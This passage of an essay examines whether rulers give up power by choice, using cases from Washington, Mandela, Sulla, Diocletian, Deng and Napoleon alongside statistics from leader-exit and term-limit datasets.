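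Some evidence also suggests that Washington preferred private life. In his letter to Lafayette of 1 February 1784, he contrasts his own quiet at Mount Vernon with the soldier who is always chasing fame and the statesman who lies awake planning to ruin other countries, "as if this Globe was insufficient for us all". His view resembles Cineas's advice to Pyrrhus, that he could enjoy his leisure without conquering more countries first. However, Washington wrote the letter less than six weeks after resigning, and people often enjoy retirement at first, so it may not show a lasting preference.

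Washington's retirement didn't last. Joseph Hillman, in an article for Mount Vernon, explains that resigning won Washington immense respect, which made it hard for him to stay at home. He presided over the Constitutional Convention in 1787 and became president in 1789, both by unanimous vote. Giving up command of the army therefore helped to bring him a far more powerful office. He can't have planned this, because the office didn't exist in 1783. But an ambitious person who has read about Washington could resign in the hope of a similar result, so later resignations that win great esteem are harder to interpret.

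### Washington's refusal of a third term

Washington's departure from the presidency is a better example because he could have stayed. The Constitution then set no limit on re-election. *What Washington Thought of a Third Term* quotes an account in which even popular opposition leaders had to promise him their votes to have a chance of becoming electors, who formally choose the president. Hamilton told him in July 1796 that hardly anyone would risk serious opposition.

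George Washington had been trying to leave the presidency for years before he did. When he took office in 1789, he meant to stay for two years at most. In the first months he was bedridden for twelve weeks by an illness from which he never fully recovered. Before the end of his first term, he drafted a farewell and asked James Madison to improve it. He complained to Madison of age, failing powers, fatigue and a lack of aptitude for legal questions, but let others persuade him to serve again.

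In Washington's second term the newspapers turned on him, especially over the Jay Treaty with Britain, which many Americans thought gave too much away. In December 1795 he complained of a "torrent of abuse". The following May, when John Jay urged him to stay until the storm had passed, he answered that such attacks and his age had "worn away my mind more than my body", and that he needed rest for the short time he had left. He said he would retire unless events made it dishonourable.

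Age can end a career in two ways, and both appear in this letter. A person with little time left may want to spend it differently, which is the second premise of the argument, or the work may have become exhausting. Fatigue makes power take more effort but may not reduce the desire for it, so even someone who could never have enough power might retire because he was worn out. Most of what Washington wrote about age concerns fatigue.

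Washington seems to have had no principled objection to long tenure. *What Washington Thought of a Third Term* points out that his draft farewell mentions rotation in office only in a hesitant aside, as something the public might find more congenial. If he had believed that nobody should serve more than two terms, he would hardly have bothered to cite his health as a reason to leave. Later presidents turned his example into a rule that he had not stated.

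In his Farewell Address, Washington called his years in office "a uniform sacrifice of inclination to the opinion of duty". He thought duty had kept him in the presidency and that he was now leaving because he wanted to. He had said the same things in private letters to close advisers four years before he left. Those letters are stronger evidence than the address, because politicians of his time were expected to sound reluctant in public.

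Three years later, Washington's allies tried again to persuade him to seek a third term. Governor Jonathan Trumbull of Connecticut wrote that the country needed him back, in a letter that took four weeks to arrive, according to Mount Vernon's *The Secret Plot to Push Washington Into a Third Term*. Washington replied the day after it arrived. He argued that voters now followed party rather than reputation, so the other side could "set up a broomstick, and call it a true son of Liberty", and its supporters would vote for it. He added that he was in good health but declining in other respects, and that opponents would accuse him of having hidden his ambition all along.

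That last fear is the clearest sign that concern for esteem held Washington back. He was the country's most admired man and had become famous for giving up power, so returning would have put that reputation at risk. He also doubted that his name would win any votes from the other party, which weakens the point a little. He had already returned to command the army in 1798, when war with France seemed likely, but he never led it into the field. He died in December 1799, so he would have served two years and nine months of a third term if he had taken one in 1796.

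### Mandela's single term

Nelson Mandela became South Africa's first democratically elected president in May 1994, aged 75, and stepped down in June 1999. He could not have been president for life, because the constitution allowed only two five-year terms, according to John Matisonn, a journalist who had worked in Mandela's administration (WFAE, 2013). But Mandela could easily have had a second term. His party, the African National Congress (ANC), won about 66% of the vote in 1999 without him as its candidate, a larger share than it had won with him in 1994.

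Nelson Mandela's promise to leave office dates from his swearing-in, according to South African History Online's *SA President Nelson Mandela to step down*, and he confirmed it on television in July 1996. When *The Independent* asked him at 76 about a second term, he said "Oh no, definitely not". He pointed out that he would be 79 or 80 in 1999 and didn't think an octogenarian should be meddling in politics.

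Mandela's promise not to stand again made concern for his reputation a stronger restraint. After repeatedly ruling out another term, he would have looked grasping if he had changed his mind, whereas a president who had said nothing could have stood again and called it service. He bound himself this way when he was most popular and had least need to, which suggests that he meant it.

The ANC also played a large part in both Mandela's becoming president and his leaving office. Shortly before he left, he told journalists that he had never wanted to be president and that the party had "literally forced" him, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. South Africa's parliament elects the president, so the largest party in effect chooses one, and in December 1997 Mandela handed the leadership of the ANC to Thabo Mbeki. To stay on after that, he would have had to compete with his own deputy for the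 party leadership. Cyril Ramaphosa had also been a strong candidate to succeed him, and a party with two such candidates was unlikely to beg an 80-year-old to continue. Like Washington in 1783, Mandela had the most freedom to choose well before he left.

If Mandela never wanted the presidency, his leaving it doesn't show that power had satisfied him. It fits better with his seeing power as a means to a goal he could complete. South African History Online says he thought one term was enough because he had laid the foundation for a better future. Ending white minority rule and holding the country together for the first few years afterward was an enormous task, but it could be finished. A politician who describes his purpose as building "a better South Africa" can always find a reason to stand again.

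Nelson Mandela remained active in public life after leaving the presidency in 1999. He set up three foundations and kept what UCT News (2013), from the University of Cape Town, calls a relentless schedule until the early 2000s. He died at 95, nine years after a second term would have ended, though he could not have known he would live that long. He gave his age as the reason for leaving office, and his energy afterwards suggests he meant that an old man shouldn't run a government. He was still quite willing to telephone governments himself.

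In a discussion of Africa, Brookings, an American research institute, describes Nelson Mandela as one of fewer than a handful of leaders who stepped down voluntarily. That count presumably excludes presidents who left at the end of their last legal term, as most winners of the Ibrahim Prize did. Mandela's case counts for more than theirs because he could have sought another term.

### Sulla

Lucius Cornelius Sulla passed nearly all the same tests after a career of mass killing. He twice marched on Rome with his own army, and in 82 BC he became dictator without the six-month limit that had applied to Cincinnatus. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The state took their property, which often ended up with his friends. Ancient writers disagree about the number of victims, but the higher figures reach several thousand. He rewrote the constitution to strengthen the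 senate and severely weaken the tribunes. Then he gave up the dictatorship, served a year as consul, and by 79 BC was living as a private citizen near the Bay of Naples.

The Greek historian Appian, writing more than two centuries later, was astonished that Sulla gave up power voluntarily after killing so many people. He concluded that Sulla had had enough of war, power and Rome, and had come to love the countryside. No other ancient or modern writer on these six rulers makes the case for satiation so directly. But Appian was guessing at Sulla's motive, as he more or less admits.

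He also gives a less romantic explanation. Sulla had settled 120,000 former soldiers on land around Italy, and 10,000 slaves he had freed lived in Rome, so anyone who attacked him would have had to face them. Sulla had largely removed the danger that kept Herd's monarchs in office, partly by killing people who might have posed it. His laws were in place and his supporters filled the senate, so he had little need for the office.

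Sulla may have kept more power after he resigned than a private citizen should. Plutarch says that the day before he died, Sulla sent for a local official who was putting off paying a public debt and had his servants strangle the man. Sulla died in 78 BC at about 60, so he had only a year or so to change his mind about giving up power.

Sulla cared enough about his reputation to spend his last months on his memoirs, but there is no sign that he resigned to improve it. The next dictator, Julius Caesar, was not impressed by the resignation and had himself made dictator for life. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Caesar said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship.

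### Diocletian

If Diocletian abdicated voluntarily, he was the first Roman emperor to do so. He took power in AD 284 and later divided the work among four rulers, two senior and two junior, so successors were already in place. He fell seriously ill in 304, and when he appeared in public the following March, after rumours of his death, people hardly recognised him. On 1 May 305 he gave up the throne and retired to a fortified palace at Split, on the Croatian coast.

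The Christian writer Lactantius says that Galerius, one of the junior rulers, bullied the sick Diocletian into abdicating by threatening civil war. If that is true, Diocletian fails two of the tests. But Lactantius hated both men for persecuting Christians, and he is unlikely to have heard a private conversation between them. Diocletian had begun building his palace years before he fell ill, and his fellow senior emperor, Maximian, abdicated on the same day in Milan, which suggests that the abdication was planned. Diocletian may have intended to retire eventually and left sooner because he was ill.

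Diocletian's later behaviour is easier to interpret. In 308, as the system of shared rule was collapsing, his former colleagues asked him to return. He reportedly replied that they would not ask if they could see the cabbages he had planted with his own hands. The remark comes from a late Roman summary of the emperors' lives and may be embellished. The refusal itself seems genuine, and it suggests that office no longer tempted him even when he was well enough to garden. Maximian had faced the same mortality and abdicated under the same plan, but he had never wanted to step down and was calling himself emperor again within two years of doing so.

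Retirement had its dangers even for Diocletian. After Galerius died, another emperor exiled Diocletian's daughter. Diocletian no longer had an army, so he could do little more than write letters begging for her return, and these failed.

### Deng Xiaoping

Deng Xiaoping led China from the late 1970s without ever being head of state, head of government or, formally, leader of the Communist Party. His most important post was chairman of the commission that controls the army. In 1987 he left the party's top committees but kept the army post. The leadership privately agreed to keep consulting him on major questions. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, told the visiting Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev about this agreement in May 1989. A few weeks later Deng backed the use of troops against protesters in Beijing, and Zhao, who had opposed it, lost his position.

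Deng Xiaoping gave up the chairmanship of the party's Central Military Commission in November 1989, at 85, and that of its state counterpart the following spring. After that his best-known title was honorary president of the Chinese bridge association. The leadership had been slowing market reform, and in early 1992 he toured southern China to argue for speeding it up. The party adopted his position that autumn.

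Deng gave up his formal offices between 1987 and 1990, but a list of those offices would not show most of the power he still had. That power rested on decades of personal ties with generals and senior officials, which he couldn't have handed to a successor even if he had wanted to. A younger man with the same ties could have ruled for twenty years without holding office.

Deng Xiaoping had serious reasons for giving up his titles. In 1980, after watching Mao Zedong hold on to power until he died, he criticised the practice of letting officials serve for life. In 1989 he said it was dangerous for a country's fate to depend on the prestige of one or two people. His age and a wish to establish orderly succession could both explain his decision, but neither means that he was tired of directing China. At 87 he was still travelling around the country to tell his successors what to do.

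## How reigns end and how often by choice

The appendix to *Hazards or Hassles* (2014), Amanda Licht's study of whether economic sanctions bring leaders down, dates the end of Deng Xiaoping's rule to his death in 1997, although he had given up his official posts by 1990. This dating groups him with Mao and Franco, who ruled until they died. Anyone who counts how often rulers leave by choice has to make hundreds of decisions like this one. The argument's fourth premise, that powerful people tend to stop or step down, depends on that count.

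### What the datasets count

*Introducing Archigos*, a 2009 article by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, tries to identify who actually held power in each of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It disregards formal titles where possible. For example, it counts Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although someone else was president. The data cover 3,025 periods of rule, and a later version running to 2015 has 3,409, according to peacesciencer's *Archigos* page. The table leaves out 169 leaders still in office and three whose exit is unknown.

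| How the period of rule ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful replacement, including retirement | 1,955 | 68.5% |
| Overthrow or assassination | 577 | 20.2% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6.4% |
| Removal by a foreign state | 72 | 2.5% |
| Retirement because of ill health | 60 | 2.1% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |

More than two-thirds of these leaders left office lawfully, but not necessarily by choice. Goemans and colleagues put voluntary retirement, term limits and election defeats in one category, so a prime minister who lost an election is counted the same way as one who chose to retire.

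Licht tried to separate these cases by recording whether each departing leader's successor was an ally or a rival. When a leader had resigned, she also checked news reports for popular unrest, discontent within the government and fear of a coup. Of the 672 lawful exits in her sample, 441 (about two-thirds) involved a rival taking over or a leader resigning under severe pressure. These exits look orderly in Archigos but were political defeats. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) later presented a dataset devoted to lawful exits.

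Dictators leave lawfully much less often. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. He codes voluntary departures, typically to retire, as "resignation", with separate codes for leaders who could have stood again but chose not to and those who reached a term limit. An online guide to his data, *svolik_leader*, lists 643 periods of rule with a known ending. Coups ended 202 of them (31%), death or sickness ended 86 (13%), and 59 (9%) ended when interim leaders left at the time they had promised.

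The guide gives figures only for these three most common endings, so resignation accounts for at most 59 cases, or 9%, and possibly far fewer. Carbone and Pellegata, who compiled data on all 54 African countries from 1960 to 2015, describe a similar history in which, for a long time, personal rulers either overstayed or fell quickly to coups.

The most recent project, which covers rulers since 1789, codes voluntary exits separately. In *Codebook*, Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to distinguish leaders who abdicated or retired voluntarily from those who left lawfully for other reasons, such as losing an election. Retirement because of ill health has its own code. The codebook contains definitions but no results, and it has no separate question about whether the leader could have stayed. Researchers must therefore judge for themselves whether a king who abdicated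 during mass protests did so voluntarily.

### Presidents who reach a term limit

A president who reaches the end of the last legal term must either leave or find a way round the law. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 such cases in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018. A president who extended his term and then reached the new limit could be counted twice. Presidents made 60 attempts to get round the limit, and 40 succeeded.

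| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of the presidents tried to stay, but their count of 60 attempts among 234 presidents is only 26%. Six of those attempts would have benefited a past or future president rather than the current one. They also say that about half of the leaders who reached a limit outside the strongest democracies tried to stay.

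None of the 60 simply ignored the constitution. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again. Parliament drafted an amendment, and 98.9% of voters approved it. Kagame announced only afterward, with a show of reluctance, that he would stand. He kept power without appearing to seek it, which may have spared him some of the disapproval people feel toward those who want status too openly.

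Most failed attempts to stay in office were amendments that met widespread popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to the national legislature. Courts were much less of an obstacle. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a president from staying, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010, and courts helped presidents stay in 30% of the successful cases. Many presidents who left on time therefore did so because other people stopped them from staying.

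More recent cases follow the same patterns. Versteeg and colleagues left out Xi Jinping because his second term as China's president had not yet ended, and he began a third in March 2023. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies appointed judges who reinterpreted a ban on immediate re-election so that he could run in 2024. In July 2025 his party amended the constitution to allow unlimited re-election and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. In Togo, a new constitution moved most presidential powers to a post with no term limit, and President Faure Gnassingbé took that post in May 2025.

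Other presidents have obeyed their limits. Nana Akufo-Addo of Ghana left in January 2025 after two terms, and Gabriel Boric of Chile left in March 2026 because the constitution bars consecutive terms. Boric was 40 and can run again in 2029. A president who obeys a ban on consecutive terms may be waiting to return. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept such a ban because they can hope to come back.

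Obeying a term limit is therefore weak evidence that a president has had enough. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he wanted to overstay but never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues rightly don't count this as an attempt, but he was not satisfied. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba dropped his plan for a third term the day before his supporters were due to introduce a bill to allow it, when he realised the bill might fail. Versteeg and colleagues count this as a failed attempt, whereas Licht's list records only that he reached a term limit and handed over to an ally.

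Obeying a term limit is weaker evidence that a president has had enough of power than leaving early would be. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20% of presidents have had enough by the end of their last term, and that 95% of these obey the limit, compared with 70% of the rest. Overall, 75% then obey, close to the 74% in the data who made no attempt to stay. Learning that a president obeyed raises the chance that he had had enough only from 20% to 25%.

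Suppose that 20% of satisfied presidents leave one term before the law requires it, as Mandela did, but only 2% of the others do. Learning that a president left early then raises the chance that he was satisfied from 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but leaving early is stronger evidence of satisfaction than leaving on time, because a president can have many reasons to obey the law and far fewer to leave before he has to. He may still leave early because he is ill or exhausted, so 71% may be too high.

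### How much the denominator matters

Licht's appendix can be used to estimate how often leaders gave up power by choice. She lists 60 leaders who resigned, handed over to a political ally and showed no sign of severe pressure. They include Mandela, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Léopold Senghor of Senegal and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore. The estimate depends heavily on which leaders they are compared with.

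| Comparison group | Size of group | Share who resigned to an ally without severe pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who left office | 928 | 6% |
| Those who left alive and lawfully | 685 | 9% |
| Those who left alive and lawfully, without a political defeat | 241 | 25% |
| Those who resigned in this way, died naturally in office or were overthrown at home | 294 | 20% |
| Those who resigned in this way or died naturally in office | 112 | 54% |

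Voluntary departure looks very rare in the first row partly because most of the 928 had no power left to give up when they left. A prime minister who has just lost an election, for example, can't choose to stay. The rate in the third row, which excludes such people, is four times as high. That row still includes interim leaders and presidents at their term limits, many of whom could not have stayed either, so excluding them would raise the rate further.

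The last two rows take a longer view. A dictator whom the army overthrew in his twentieth year could have retired in his nineteenth, so he arguably belongs among the rulers who chose to stay. Leaving him out because he had no choice on his last day makes rulers look more willing to leave than they were. The 54% in the last row has this fault because it excludes everyone who held on until a coup. It also makes rulers look less willing than they were, because some leaders died suddenly in their first term, before they had any reason to consider retiring.

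The number 60 is uncertain too. It leaves out leaders who retired willingly and saw a rival win the next election, and it includes several whose departures were hardly voluntary. Bob Hawke of Australia lost a vote of his own party in 1991. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr of Iraq gave way in 1979 to Saddam Hussein, who probably forced him out. Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan was dying when he made way for his son in 2003. Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia seems to have retired willingly in 2003, but he became prime minister again in 2018, at 92. If a third of the 60 don't belong on the list, the 25% in the third row falls to 17%.

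The study of term limits gives an equally unstable answer. Of the 234 presidents who reached a limit, 174 (74%) made no attempt to stay, but many of them governed countries where an attempt would have been hopeless. If all 60 attempts came from leaders outside the strongest democracies, and about half of those leaders tried, there were roughly 120 of them. On that estimate, 40 stayed, 20 tried and failed, and 60 left without trying.

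Nobody knows how many of those last 60 presidents could have stayed in power. If two-thirds would have succeeded, the same rate as among those who tried, then 40 gave up power they could have kept. Another 40 kept it, so the voluntary rate would be 50%. But presidents who expect to fail are less likely to try, so fewer of the 60 may have been able to stay. If only ten could have, the voluntary rate would be 20%.

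Treisman examined all democratizations since 1800 in *Democracy by mistake* and concluded that deliberate choice by those in power can help to explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and weakened themselves by mistake. Even rulers who chose democracy deliberately had not necessarily satisfied their ambition, since the motives Treisman considers include preventing a revolution and getting citizens to fight in a war.

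The records therefore support a modest version of the fourth premise. Perhaps a fifth to a half of leaders with a real choice eventually give up office, depending on who counts as having a choice. Giving up office is far more common among them than its 6% share of all exits suggests, but it is not common enough to call a tendency, and some of these leaders left for reasons other than satisfied ambition.

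### What happens to rulers after they leave

Rulers may also stay in power because they fear what will happen to them if they leave, in which case the rarity of voluntary exits is weak evidence of their ambition. Goemans and colleagues recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of losing office. They count refuge in a foreign embassy as exile and house arrest as imprisonment.

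| How the leader lost office | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful replacement | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Overthrow at home | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by a foreign state | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) argues that researchers should study how leaders expect to lose office as well as whether they expect to lose it. A leader who faces exile or death if he loses office may reasonably start or prolong a war that gives him a small chance of survival, even if the war is otherwise a bad idea.

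Rulers may still stay because leaving is dangerous, even though lawful exits in these figures were nearly always safe. Most of the people who left lawfully had little to fear. Dictators who expected prison were more likely to stay, so the first row is missing retirements that might have gone badly.

A better comparison comes from 56 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 2004. Goemans and colleagues found that 16 of the previous rulers (29%) went into exile or prison. Some of them had already lost power by force, so the risk for a dictator who negotiated his departure may have been lower.

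If a dictator who allows a democratic transition now has a 29% chance of being punished, and one who is overthrown has an 81% chance, then staying is safer only if he thinks his chance of being overthrown is below about 35%. This assumes that a dictator who stays and isn't overthrown dies peacefully in office. In Svolik's data, coups ended 31% of dictators' reigns, and 61% ended irregularly, a category that includes coups, revolts and civil wars. On these averages, an ordinary dictator was no safer staying in office and may have been in more danger.

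Fear still explains some decisions to stay. A dictator with a loyal army may estimate his chance of being overthrown at 10%, in which case staying carries only an 8% risk of punishment. He may also prefer a large danger in fifteen years to a smaller one next month. The calculation also treats exile and execution as equally bad, which no ruler would. But if safety were all that mattered, the most vulnerable dictators would be the most eager to leave. Many of them instead stayed until someone removed them.

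Handing power to an ally doesn't always protect a ruler who steps down. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, resigned in 1982 in favour of his prime minister, Paul Biya. The two quarrelled, and Ahidjo was in exile within a year. Biya has stayed in office since, and won an eighth term in October 2025 at the age of 92.

Leaving politics can be dangerous where every government persecutes its rivals. In Haiti, 64% of former leaders suffered exile, prison or death after they lost office, and between 1908 and 1915 one president after another met such a fate. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people still wanted the job because a contender who stayed out of power might also face persecution, without the chance to get rich first. This is close to Hobbes's explanation of why people who want only safety keep seeking power. The danger of staying out makes Haitian presidents poor evidence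 about ambition, but it also means that personal restraint would do little to end such a struggle.

### Who reaches office and who stays there

Even if some rulers want unlimited power, they may not represent people in general. If those who want influence most are also the most eager to compete for office, people in general are less ambitious than records of rulers suggest.

Time in office adds a second kind of selection, because rulers who are willing to leave do so and the others remain. If half of 100 new rulers have a 20% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 5% chance, about five of the first group and 30 of the second will still be in power after ten years. The group less willing to leave will then make up 85% of the remaining rulers, up from half at the start.

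This also affects how much weight to give each ruler. In the example, the willing leavers serve five years on average and the others serve 20. If each new ruler is equally likely to come from either group, a historian counting rulers would find that half were willing to go, but at any given moment reluctant leavers would govern about 80% of countries.

The real figures are similarly lopsided. The median leader in Archigos held power for 729 days, but the mean was more than twice as long, because the longest-serving 5% each ruled for over 16 years. They must account for at least 19% of all leaders' time in power. Counting exits gives a forty-year dictator the same weight as a prime minister who lasted a month, which makes departure look more common than it is for people living under long-serving rulers.

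Democratic elections don't reliably keep out people who will later refuse to leave. In 46 of the 60 attempts to get round a term limit, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election. Versteeg and colleagues don't say how many of the other 174 had also come to power that way, so this doesn't show that elected presidents are more likely to try.

The selection of ambitious people hurts the overall argument more than it helps. It protects the claim that most humans have limited ambitions, but the conclusion is about humans with great power. If they get power by competing for it, the relevant evidence is the record of previous winners. That record would matter less if the powerful person were chosen by lot or for her lack of interest in the job.

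### Death and heirs

Many rulers who avoid both overthrow and retirement stay in power until they die. Among leaders of all kinds in Archigos, about 6% of exits were natural deaths. Svolik's figure for dictators is about 13%, although it includes leaders who left because of illness.

Mortality, the argument's second premise, might lead rulers to give up power so they can spend their last years on something else, but often they die in office instead. Archigos records 184 leaders who died naturally in office and 60 who retired because of ill health, a ratio of about three to one. Some of the deaths were too sudden to allow any choice. But a ruler who governs from his hospital bed knows he is mortal and still wants power, so mortality limits how long his ambition lasts but does not reduce it.

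When a dictator dies in office, his regime usually survives him. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime continued in 92% of cases among 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. Licht's figures, which include democracies, similarly show that power did not pass to a rival after 45 of 52 natural deaths. One reason may be that the dead ruler's ministers and generals stand to lose their positions, and perhaps their freedom, if they fight over the succession and an outsider wins.

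Licht recorded only the immediate successor, so some of these handovers were less successful than they look. When Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984, his prime minister took over, but the army seized power about a week later.

Even if a regime survives, its next leader may have different aims. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him, and Spain was a democracy about three years after Franco's death. Deng, who had served under Mao, reversed much of Mao's economic policy while keeping the party in control. A successor most reliably inherits instrumental goals. He has the same enemies and the same supporters to reward, and needs to stay in power to deal with both, whether or not he shares his predecessor's love of conquest or command.

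A ruler who wants his own aims to outlast him may prefer to choose his child. In Licht's list, four republics passed directly from father to son:

- Haiti in 1971, from François Duvalier to Jean-Claude
- North Korea in 1994, from Kim Il-sung to Kim Jong-il
- Syria in 2000, from Hafez al-Assad to Bashar
- Azerbaijan in 2003, from Heydar Aliyev to Ilham

Togo followed in 2005, when the army installed Faure Gnassingbé after his father had ruled for 38 years. These cases are a small share of the 222 handovers to allies that Licht found, so most rulers outside monarchies either fail to found a dynasty or don't try.

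None of the five sons retired early. Jean-Claude Duvalier and Bashar al-Assad fled abroad when their regimes collapsed, and Kim Jong-il died in office and left power to his own son. Ilham Aliyev amended the constitution to remove his term limit, and Gnassingbé moved to an office without one. Their fathers had not retired early either. Four died in office, and the fifth was dying when he stepped down. The sons may have been ambitious by temperament or have inherited enough enemies to make retirement dangerous.

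Hereditary succession also weakens the reasoning behind the second premise. A ruler with ten years to live may still begin a fifty-year project if he cares about the result and expects his son to finish it.

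## Rulers whose aims grew with success

Napoleon is the best-known example of escalating ambition, in which a ruler's aims grow as he achieves earlier ones. In 1795 he was an officer on half pay who applied for a job modernising the Ottoman sultan's artillery, as Selin recounts in *What was Napoleon’s goal?* (2024). By 1809 he was an emperor, and he divorced his wife Josephine because they had no son to inherit his empire. If many rulers are like this, the argument's fourth premise is much weaker, because success would make powerful people less likely to stop.

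To show that a ruler's aims grew, a historian needs evidence that he wanted or planned less before a success than after it. A list of conquests can't show this, since a king who takes four provinces in ten years may have wanted all four from the start. Private letters and plans are the best evidence. Public statements are less reliable, because a weak ruler has good reason to hide large plans, and a strong one may claim that he foresaw everything.

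Even if his plans did grow, success may have changed something other than his desires. The table compares escalation with four rival explanations.

| Explanation | What success changes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating ambition | What he wants | His private plans were smaller before the success |
| Large aims that success revealed | What he admits to wanting | His private plans were just as large before it |
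| Fixed aims with new opportunities | What he can get, and how easily | He drops projects that become too difficult |
| New threats from each gain | How many enemies he has | He stops once a settlement makes him safe |
| Nobody left to say no | Who can block his plans | Ministers or a parliament blocked similar plans earlier |

These differences matter to the ruler's neighbors. A ruler who fights out of fear might stop if a treaty made him safe, and a strong garrison might stop an opportunist. A ruler whose desires keep growing might sign the treaty but want something else a few years later.

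Losing the people who could say no can greatly change what a ruler does, even if his desires stay the same. Suppose a king proposes a war every year, and each of three ministers independently blocks half of his proposals. One proposal in eight gets past all three, so he goes to war about once every eight years. If he dismisses two of the ministers, he goes to war about every other year, four times as often.

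### Napoleon

Selin, a historical novelist who documents her sources closely, warns that Napoleon was a master of propaganda. The memoirs he dictated in exile on St Helena often made his aims seem more consistent than they may have been at the time, so what he wrote and did earlier is better evidence. In August 1795 he told his brother Joseph that he only wanted to be on a battlefield. His application to serve in Turkey suggests he had no plan then to rule France, let alone Europe.

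Two years later, after a series of victories in Italy, Napoleon told a French diplomat that he had tasted command and could not give it up. *The nature of the Napoleonic Wars*, the opening chapter of Charles Esdaile's *The Wars of Napoleon*, also quotes him from this period calling his achievements so far "nothing" and saying that he wanted to leave Italy only for a similar role in France.

This is good evidence that Napoleon's plans grew between 1795 and 1797, but weaker evidence that his desires did. In 1792 his brother Lucien had written that Napoleon seemed inclined to be a tyrant and would become one if he were king. Lucien may have noticed a desire for power that Napoleon did not yet have a way to pursue.

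By 1802 Napoleon ruled France, and he then had several chances to stop while he was ahead.

| Moment | What he could probably have kept by stopping | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Peace of Amiens, 1802 | Power for life, and a France that reached the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees | Extended his control in Switzerland, Holland, Germany and Italy |
| Treaties of Tilsit, 1807 | Dominance in western and central Europe, and an alliance with Russia | Invaded Portugal |
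| Spain, 1808 | An allied Spain, including its navy | Replaced its king with his brother Joseph |
| Russia, 1812 | Most of his empire, with a war in Spain and a leaking trade blockade | Invaded Russia |
| Frankfurt proposals, 1813 | His throne, and roughly the frontiers of 1802 | Delayed, and then accepted too late |

In the summer of 1802 France was at peace with the other great powers, and Napoleon became First Consul for life at the age of 32. Fear of his enemies therefore explains little of what he did next, and new opportunities explain more, because the Swiss, the Dutch and the small Italian states could not resist him. Britain, which had itself broken the Treaty of Amiens by keeping Malta, declared war in May 1803.

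*The nature of the Napoleonic Wars* argues that another French leader might also have gone to war, because France had ambitious generals who profited from fighting and a large army it could not afford to demobilise. But the chapter finds no reason why France could not have had a settled peace, and it gives Napoleon's personality an enormous role.

Outside Europe, Napoleon often gave up his plans. After disease and resistance destroyed the army he had sent to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, he sold Louisiana to the United States. *Not So Criminal* (2007), an article on his eastern policy, points out that after failing in Egypt he never launched the attacks on British India that he kept imagining. In these cases he behaved like a man whose ambitions were fixed and very large, but who stopped pursuing those that looked too difficult.

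At Tilsit in 1807, Napoleon took almost half of Prussia's territory and made an ally of Tsar Alexander I of Russia. *The Strategies of the Napoleonic Wars* (2025) describes his European objectives as fairly consistent until then. He first wanted defensible frontiers, and soon afterwards an empire beyond them. His aims had therefore already grown, although the revolutionary governments before him had expanded theirs in the same way.

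Britain was still at war with Napoleon, and some historians think that defeating it was his real aim throughout. Nicola Todorov, cited in the same chapter, calls the invasion of England the great affair of his reign. Todorov argues that Napoleon wanted ports on the North Sea and the Baltic for an invasion fleet, and that he extended the war in Spain to tie down British troops. If so, a single victory might have satisfied him, though he had little chance of winning it after losing most of his fleet at Trafalgar in 1805. Esdaile doubts that such a coherent strategy existed, and warns historians against accepting Napoleon's own version of events.

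Napoleon's invasion of Spain is the hardest of his steps to explain unless his aims were growing. Spain had been an ally for most of the time since 1796, and relations soured only when he tried to make Spaniards stop trading with Britain. By invading, he lost the help of the Spanish navy and began a war that lasted until 1814. He was trying to seize by force much of what he already had by treaty. He may also have wanted a throne for his family, whose advancement Selin considers one of his most consistent goals. If he had this motive, it seems satiable, but making three of his brothers kings had not satisfied it by the time he moved Joseph from Naples to Madrid.

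*The Strategies of the Napoleonic Wars* argues that Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 to punish Alexander for defying him and to force Russia back into his blockade of British trade, not to add Russian land to his empire. He lost over half a million men in the invasion. The blockade was only a means to defeating Britain, so the war is an example of an instrumental goal that outgrew the goal it served.

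Napoleon's gains in 1807 helped create the danger he faced from Russia in 1812. In *General Introduction*, which opens a Cambridge history of the wars, Forrest argues that Tilsit hardened Alexander's attitude. After watching Napoleon try to push Russia out of central Europe, Alexander concluded that peace would be impossible while Napoleon ruled. The Russian general Levin Bennigsen thought the blockade would leave Russia too poor to maintain its army.

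He also invaded against the advice of his ministers, who could no longer stop him. He had suppressed the press and weakened the legislature, and in 1807 he raised the minimum age for legislators from 30 to 40 because he feared opposition. But the loss of these restraints can't be the whole explanation. In 1796, as a general of 26, he had refused his government's order to divide his army.

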